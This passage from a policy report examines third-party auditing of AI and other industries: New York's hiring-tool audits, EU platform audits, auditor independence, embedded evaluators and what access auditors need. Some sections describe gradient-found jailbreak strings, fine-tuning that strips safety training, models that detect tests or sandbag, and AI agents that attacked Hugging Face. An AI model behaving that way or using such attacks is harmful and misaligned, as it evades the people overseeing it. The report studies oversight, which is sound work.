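Some of the published audits were poorly done. The city's rules let auditors use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. In some cases, the auditor generated the tool's scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every large group nearly the same result, so the impact ratios are close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's formula because it divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

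The rules are partly to blame for this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. One company may account for several of these, but the difference is too large to blame on a few borderline cases. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI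 hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had relied on complaints, but few applicants know enough to complain. They learn about a tool mainly from the notice the employer must give them, so an employer that ignores the law completely is less likely to attract a complaint than one that follows it carelessly. The department has promised to carry out most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells audits under this law and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The promise to look for violations is an improvement, but employers still decide whether the law covers them.

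The law led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer, and the law does not require anyone to audit recruiters.

### The EU's annual audits of large platforms

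Article 37 of the Digital Services Act avoids several of New York's problems. The European Commission names the platforms and search engines that the Act covers, so a company can't exempt itself. Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the report and send it to the Commission. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty and, unless the opinion is "positive", recommends how to comply and by when. Weaknesses in these audits are therefore better evidence about auditing itself than weaknesses in New York's.

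Article 37 calls for "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). This is the higher of the two levels that accountants use, and accountants do most of the work. EY, Deloitte and KPMG conducted 17 of the first 19 audits, which companies published in late 2024, as Albert (2025) notes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

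These auditors do give their clients bad news. In the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained negative findings, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion. An audit covers dozens of duties, and failing a few is usually enough for that result. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%.

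#### Strict about notices, cautious about risks

The auditors' opinions varied greatly from one duty to another. The table gives KPMG's figures for the second round, rounded to whole percentages.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
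| Protect the privacy, safety and security of minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can easily prove that a platform sent a notice late, but to decide whether it has done enough about threats to elections, the auditor must first decide how much is enough. Auditors mostly avoided doing so. Albert read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had largely checked whether companies had documented a process for assessing risks, which is close to what Power described. Only X received any negative opinions on these duties. That may be because platforms are better at assessing risks than at sending notices, but the audits can't establish this because the auditors rarely judged the assessments themselves.

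Auditors also let companies define the rules. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's audit of Facebook mostly copied its criteria from the law and added "management's definition" of unclear terms. EY's contract said it would not give legal interpretations. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook defined this as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user for 24 hours. The audit was useful because the public would probably not have learned this otherwise. But an auditor who only checks whether Facebook follows its own definition cannot say whether that definition satisfies the law.

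#### Assurance without the algorithm

The Act also covers recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each user sees. These systems are a main reason for regulating large platforms, and the law gives auditors access to the relevant data. Yet EY said in its report on YouTube that it did not give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in other reports.

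EY's explanation was that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely. Holznagel replies that this is a reason to test them. EY can still give reasonable assurance about narrower facts, such as whether a platform offers a certain setting. But a reader who sees a positive opinion on recommender systems may well assume that someone examined how those systems behave.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors checked that users can change what a platform recommends. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the setting existed and was easy to reach. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after a change and reported that the setting had an effect, but not how large. EY reached positive conclusions with both methods. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence about how TikTok's system had behaved over the whole period, and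 gave TikTok a negative conclusion. KPMG was the most open about the limits of its evidence and gave the worst result, so a company comparing auditors might prefer one that is less open about those limits.

Auditors also accepted weak evidence about minors. The Act bans platforms from showing advertising based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In its audit of Meta, EY interpreted this as referring to the age the user had given. EY also reported that YouTube sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy", but EY published no error rate. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four first-round reports, and the confidential versions may contain more. The researchers suggest using fake accounts to observe what the platforms recommend and advertise.

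Platforms must offer recommendations that do not use profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram offered this option but did not keep it switched on. Even a simple test might have caught this, but EY did not mention it as a problem, perhaps because it had never said what a genuine choice would require.

#### Audits during an investigation

Auditors often gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, so the public learned least about the regulator's main concerns. In Facebook's first audit, EY skipped 14 provisions, including those on minors and systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating them. The accounting firms' industry group had advised its members that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. That is a fair reason for caution, but an auditor could still say what its own evidence shows.

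X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did give conclusions on the duties under investigation. It found, among other faults, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out the recommendations on these duties, partly because the Commission might later disagree with them. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the industry group and withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audits. One case can't settle that, and 17 of the first 19 services kept their auditors. But X dropped the most critical auditor of the first round, apparently without penalty.

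The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It relied on its own investigation, which began in 2023. Audits may help the Commission decide what to investigate, but it still has to do much of the investigating itself.

#### The third round

Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December, before all of them had appeared, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Pornhub again refused to verify the ages of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI did what supporters of auditing hope auditors will do, but Pornhub still did not change. A third negative opinion would probably achieve little unless the Commission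 acts on it.

The criteria for protecting minors have improved. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, asking users their age is no longer enough. Most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines, and auditors can make the same comparison. ChatGPT's search service will also need annual audits now that the Act covers it. Auditors who gave no assurance on a video platform's algorithm may find a language model even harder to audit.

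### Whether audits lead to fixes

Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, studied when audits lead to accountability. Their examples from outside universities often ended in sanctions or changes, according to *Can AI be Accountable?* For instance, the UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok for misusing children's data. Birhane and colleagues argue that an audit needs a clear purpose as well as a good test, and warn that audits can be ineffective or harmful. Their successful examples include cases where regulators had the power to punish, so the examples are weaker evidence for audits that nobody has to act on.

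Judging by the EU's figures, companies fixed some specific faults between the first two rounds of audits. In KPMG's comparison, the share of negative opinions fell from roughly 63% to 19% for platforms' public archives of advertisements, from 26% to 5% for manipulative design, and from between 13% and 25% to zero for recommender systems. But it rose from 15% to 43% for telling people about decisions, and KPMG saw little evidence that fixes to content moderation would last.

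These figures could also improve even if the platforms changed nothing. Auditors may have become more lenient or withheld more conclusions, and four services were new to the second round. KPMG is also one of the auditors. The civil liberties group Liberties independently compared companies' own risk reports from the same two years and found no meaningful progress in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Companies seem to have improved most where an auditor could point to a missing label or database field.

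The evidence from New York is even weaker. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Most reports did not identify the tool's version, so a better ratio might reflect a fairer tool, different applicants or a different choice of data. Nobody can tell from these audits whether the law has reduced discrimination.

None of these studies compares audited companies with similar ones that were not audited. The follow-up to Gender Shades came closer to doing so, but it covered only five companies. The strongest evidence on how to make audits work comes from outside AI, in a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

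### Which doubts survive

Better auditors alone would not have made Local Law 144 work. The city would still have let employers decide whether the law covered them and hide bad results at little risk, and it would still have relied on complaints that applicants had no way to make. Legislators could fix much of this by covering every tool that scores applicants, requiring auditors to send each report to a public register, and paying for random inspections. Some auditors also invented scores, a separate problem that the city could reduce by banning test data or requiring a clear warning.

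The EU's record is a better test of Power's argument and supports a limited version of it. The auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative opinion, so they did more than perform a ritual. But their work came closest to ritual on systemic risks and recommender systems, where the possible harm is greatest. To fix this, auditors need criteria that define what is good enough and a reason to apply them even when the client objects, rather than longer reports.

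The objection that audit standards are immature is sound, but that doesn't mean governments should wait. The EU's guidelines on minors came after audits had begun, and they now give auditors firmer criteria. It would be better for governments to start with duties that auditors can already judge, and to avoid treating a favourable opinion on other duties as proof of safety.

There is much less evidence about small companies. Neither record shows what audits cost them or whether any left the market, so the claim that audits entrench large AI developers remains untested. The audit business is already concentrated. Three accounting firms dominated the EU's first round, and three specialist firms produced 56% of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

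The FRONTIER Act would avoid some of New York's mistakes, because developers could not decide for themselves whether it covered them or withhold a bad report from the government. But IVOs would have to decide whether a catastrophic risk is "acceptable", which is much more like judging systemic risk than checking whether a notice went out on time. Unless the government gives them clearer criteria, IVOs may well be firm about missing documents but give only vague opinions on whether a model is safe.

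## Who chooses, pays and disciplines the auditor

X was free to replace the most critical auditor of the EU's first round because the Digital Services Act lets each platform choose and pay its own auditor. New York's hiring law does the same, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers choose among licensed IVOs. The hope of repeat business can strongly influence a small audit firm. If the firm earns $800,000 a year, including $200,000 from Norvale, a harsh report on Norvale puts a quarter of its income at risk.

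Letting companies choose their auditors can do damage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Velmar's new model is unsafe, and any competent auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If Velmar is assigned an auditor, the chance of a wrong pass is 20%. If it can talk to five auditors and hire the one who seems most likely to pass the model, the chance that at least one of them would pass it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, assuming their mistakes are independent.

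### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to remove this conflict comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for some of the factories.

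The researchers took 473 plants in and around two cities and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool
- other technicians went back to some of the plants, also chosen at random, and repeated the measurements
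- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors hired by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful about the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so they evidently already knew how to measure emissions.

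The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity and water. More truthful audits might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had been unwilling to act.

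Duflo and colleagues conclude that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective. But the new rules were all introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors randomly, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements.

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to chimney emissions. The method carries over best to hiring tools like Norvale's, because there are many of them and a second auditor with the same records can recalculate an impact ratio in an afternoon. New York could assign auditors at random and recheck a sample of their reports without any new technique.

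Such a scheme is harder to apply to frontier developers because there are so few of them, and few organisations can audit one. With three qualified auditors, random assignment each year would send the same auditor back to Velmar every three years on average, so both sides would expect to meet again. Rechecking is also harder, because another team can repeat a test only if Velmar has kept the exact version of the model and the auditor has kept the prompts and settings, and no instrument can measure whether Velmar has done enough about a risk. A regulator could get around part of this problem by occasionally giving auditors a model with a planted fault, as in auditing games, and seeing who finds it.

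### Enron, Wirecard and the inspection of auditors

Financial auditing has a much longer record, though with few experiments. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other services, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both sources of income at risk. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and some of Enron's accountants had previously worked for Andersen. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work.

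Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, to hire the auditor. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The partner in charge must change every five years, and a firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit while at the firm within the past year. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, but each company still pays its own auditor.

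Inspection seems to improve audits. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to let it inspect their audit firms. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because the countries that refused may differ in other ways.

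Even so, poor work is common. The PCAOB found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The board has also had trouble with its own independence. KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, so that KPMG could tidy up those files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

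The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. For several years EY reportedly did not check with the Singapore bank that was supposed to hold much of the money, and relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. *Financial Times* journalists had raised doubts long before, and Germany's financial regulator had responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of them.

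Wirecard's auditor worked under European independence rules that were stricter than America's in some respects, including limits on how long a company may keep the same firm. Those rules could not make up for the auditor's failure to check the most important fact at its source. AI auditors who accept Velmar's own test logs without rerunning any tests take a similar risk, however independent they are.

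### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing financial ties | Readers can discount a report from a dependent auditor | The auditor is still dependent |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Auditors have less reason to please a future employer | Old friendships and shareholdings; fewer people available |
| Rotating auditors | A newcomer has no past mistakes to defend | The newcomer has to learn the company from scratch, and the company may choose a lenient one |
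| A levy paid into a common fund | The company cannot withhold or increase the fee | The company may still choose the auditor |
| Random assignment | The company cannot shop for leniency | The auditor may lack the right skills |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator can match skills to risks | The regulator may have favourites or face political pressure |
| An auditor of auditors | Someone can discover and punish careless work | It needs experts and independence of its own |

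Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms of engagement. Without standard terms, auditors can compete for Velmar's business before any testing begins by offering a narrower scope or agreeing to publish less. If every contract gave the auditor the same minimum scope and rights, Velmar would gain less by shopping around. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

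A small levy could be enough. If frontier developers together spent $100 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.2% would raise $200 million for audits. But if companies still chose their auditors, an auditor would lose just as much income by losing a client, so a levy alone would not solve the main problem. Taking away companies' power to hire and dismiss auditors is therefore probably more important than changing who pays.

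In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a policy framework that would require the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers to prevent "evaluator shopping". Anthropic also asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding.

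Such a system could work better than random assignment when there are few auditors, because it could send the most work to those with the best record. But someone would have to know which auditors had been right. If developers did the rating, they would reward leniency. Ratings based on repeated tests, planted faults and problems discovered after an audit would reward accuracy, although catastrophes are too rare to affect the ratings much.

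A body that inspects auditors could produce these ratings. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) also draw on financial auditing to argue that professional AI auditors should work under government oversight. California's register will list the auditors, but judging the quality of their work requires inspection. After the KPMG affair, inspectors should probably wait until the last moment to choose which audits to reopen.

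### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this and asked governments to require it of other companies.

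Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

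Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to more businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture's evaluators may do excellent work, but a critical report could hurt sales of a product their own company helps sell. Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit because of a similar conflict of interest at Enron.

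The arrangement with METR avoids this particular conflict. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, a Ukrainian news report (Syzov, 2026), says six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on similar risks. It cannot veto publication but may redact certain kinds of information.

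Critics object to auditors having desks at the company and working alongside its staff. Andersen's staff also had desks at Enron. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that embedding auditors is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo said auditors could get a badge, have drinks with the staff on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. This can happen without anyone offering them anything improper.

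Supporters of embedding auditors reply that auditors who keep their distance miss too much. Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and question the people who made them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report from outside in 2025, it was able to interview only one employee. Chiodo, who distrusts auditors socialising with staff at Friday drinks, also insists that auditors mainly need access to people. Both sides can therefore agree that auditors learn a lot from contact with staff, but they disagree about whether auditors can stay critical while they learn.

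Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. Supervisors there learn things they could not learn from reports, but a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its own supervisors had often become too deferential to the banks. Bank supervisors also work for the public, and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them.

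Embedding evaluators inside AI companies is worth trying, because otherwise nobody outside the companies sees how they train and use unreleased models. It would be safer if individual evaluators rotated after a year or two, and if colleagues who had never worked at the company reviewed their conclusions. An employer or regulator that the company doesn't control should also choose the evaluators.

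### California's ASSURE Act

California lawmakers are considering something close to this last arrangement. The ASSURE Act (AB 1) would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Large frontier developers are those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. The FRONTIER Act's audits would start at a higher level of spending.

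If the state assigned evaluators, Velmar could not choose a friendly one or dismiss a critical one. Evaluators could still grow too close to Velmar's staff, and Bauer-Kahan's summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators.

The bill would also let the government act on auditors' findings. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally or releasing it, and report critical safety incidents to the government within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. California's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Gujarat's plants reduced their pollution under a regulator with comparable power.

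Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supports it. It still has to pass both chambers, and Gavin Newsom's successor as governor would then decide whether to sign it. Congress could also block it. Newsweek notes that a draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and the FRONTIER Act would also pre-empt state rules on outside audits.

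### Dependence without a fee

An auditor that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's help. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits. Running a capable model thousands of times is expensive, so credits can be worth as much as a fee. A developer that disliked an audit could withdraw them and make the next audit smaller, without disputing the findings. A common fund could pay for computing as well as salaries.

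Philanthropy can replace some of this support. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to make it much less dependent on free credits. But donors can also have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety research, also led Anthropic's first large investment round.

However well funded, an auditor cannot test an unreleased model if the developer refuses access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. In it, METR asks people not to describe that work as auditing. METR's terms are much better now, but an evaluator whose reputation depends on special access could still lose that access by annoying the company that grants it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body,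 faced the same problem when Anthropic left it out of a pre-release evaluation. A contract could reduce the pressure on evaluators by fixing the period of access in advance and requiring the developer to explain publicly any decision to end it early, but only a legal right of access would remove that pressure.

Auditors and developers also hire each other's staff. Miles Brundage of AVERI and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, both used to work at OpenAI. Their experience there helps make them good at examining such companies, and a rule that excluded everyone like them would leave few people able to do the work. But an evaluator who hopes to join Velmar may soften a report on it, and one who has just left may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues.

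Cooling-off periods have a serious drawback in a field that changes this fast, because someone who sits out a year misses about three major releases. A shorter ban, with a rule against auditing one's own past work, might be a reasonable compromise. Shares need a stricter rule because they can influence an evaluator long after a job change. If a former employee holds $2 million of Velmar's stock and a critical report would lower its price by 5%, publishing the report would cost that person $100,000. An evaluator in that position should sell the shares or leave the audit to someone else.

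## How much an auditor must be allowed to see

Even an independent auditor can miss a fault if Velmar shows it only the model's answers. But giving the auditor more access also increases what it could leak. People disagree about which material an audit needs and whether auditors can examine it without putting the company's secrets at risk.

### What black-box access misses

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in January 2024, when outside auditors of leading models mostly had only black-box access. An auditor with black-box access can find faults but cannot rule them out. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, since its explanation may not match the reasoning that produced its answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

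Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to find a tiny change to a photograph that makes a face recognition system fail. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers. With black-box access, the auditor may need about 30,000 queries, changing one number at a time, to learn which changes push the system towards a mistake. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate the effects of all 30,000 changes together, called the gradient, using about as much computation as a few queries.

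Text is harder, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but gradients still help an auditor choose which words to swap. The result is often gibberish that gets past a model's safeguards and that no human tester would think to type. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using open models to find such strings, then trying them on the closed ones.

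Auditors can also study what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues describe a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but one with white-box access can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to find out whether a model has recognised a test, since the model may not mention this in its answers. However, a poor classifier can miss information that the model does represent, and even a successful one doesn't show that the model acts on the information.

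An auditor who is allowed to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, can find abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Researchers have undone almost all of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. Anyone who stole Velmar's weights could do the same, so an auditor needs to fine-tune the model to find out what a thief would gain.

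Material from outside the model helps auditors find the causes of its problems. Researchers searching widely used training datasets have found hateful and abusive content that others had overlooked. Documents can reveal shortcuts the developer took, such as training on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people. Internal test results show auditors where the developer has already looked, and the developer's code can save them weeks or months of setting up experiments. Staff can explain why they made a decision or how they put a dataset together.

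Experiments since 2024 support this argument more strongly for training access and training data than for access to a model's internals. In auditing games, training the models exposed a sandbagger that investigators had missed, and searching the training data was among the most useful aids. Tools for examining internals helped in Anthropic's game but never matched the best black-box tools in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. If Velmar would grant only one more kind of access, an auditor should probably ask to train the model or search its training data rather than examine its internals.

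*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box access works on every kind of system, carries less risk of leaks and shows how the system behaves. Its value for showing behaviour has shrunk now that some models recognise tests and act differently during them. Still, many audits don't need the weights. Norvale's auditor found the deduction for employment gaps with black-box tests, records and interviews. Brundage and colleagues would match the depth of access to the audit's scope and the level of assurance it aims for.

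### Why developers hold back

In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, though Google was partly right, since auditors can seldom learn much from code alone. Developers' stronger objections concern what could happen to the material they share.

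Anthropic warned in its June 2026 framework that model weights are valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. Every extra copy adds risk. If Velmar and five auditors each held its weights and each had a 2% chance of losing them in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 11% (1 − 0.98^6). But according to Casper and colleagues, auditors who run their tests on the developer's servers can use every white-box technique without being able to copy the weights.

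Trade secrets are harder to protect because people remember them. METR has worked with several rival developers, so a careless remark could reveal one company's training methods or release dates to another. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only those evaluating a model can see its outputs. New employees practise answering awkward questions and learn not to confirm even that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it does have access to. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a competitor, since developers regularly recruit from one another.

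Users also have an interest in secrecy, because records of their conversations may include medical questions or business plans that they never expected an auditor to read. Companies can remove names first, as OpenAI did for the study that replayed ChatGPT conversations, but this may also remove information the auditor needs.

Legal privilege generally prevents courts from making a company reveal confidential advice from its lawyers, but in the US the company may lose that protection by showing the advice to outsiders. A developer that expects lawsuits after an incident therefore has a good reason to withhold some documents from auditors. It can also use privilege as an excuse to withhold documents that are merely embarrassing.

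Auditors can be hacked as well. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents it considered near-misses. In one, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server in March when a software fault switched off the login check. An attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing.

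In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's website for viewing test transcripts exposed unpublished data, including some sensitive outputs that should not have been in that database. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

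Developers are therefore right to ask about an auditor's security before sharing anything. But METR's account shows the benefit of limiting what auditors hold. The company data it lists include model outputs, access keys and details of training, but not weights, so a thief would apparently have had no model to copy.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and read or searched about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and unedited reasoning. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

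OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the evidence. This made a big difference because, for the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a broader search.

To check whether important transcripts were still missing, the researchers took 100 random messages from a separate record and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors could use this check when a company selects the evidence, if they have a second record to compare it with.

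OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. They also could not use the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

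METR had recently listed what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The table compares that list with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
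| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, some with parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| For a deeper study, to remove parts of the training data and see how behaviour changes | Nothing, for the same reason |

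METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI's terms allowed only a narrower one. The researchers could reconstruct most of what happened, but they could not determine what in the models' training had led to it.

They also had more material than they could read in six days, and they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Such mistakes are a reason to be cautious about the AI summaries of sensitive material that Brundage and colleagues suggest, because an auditor who received only the summaries would have no transcripts to check them against.

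OpenAI let METR describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but could redact any other non-public information. The private version of METR's report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also adjusted emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

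Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

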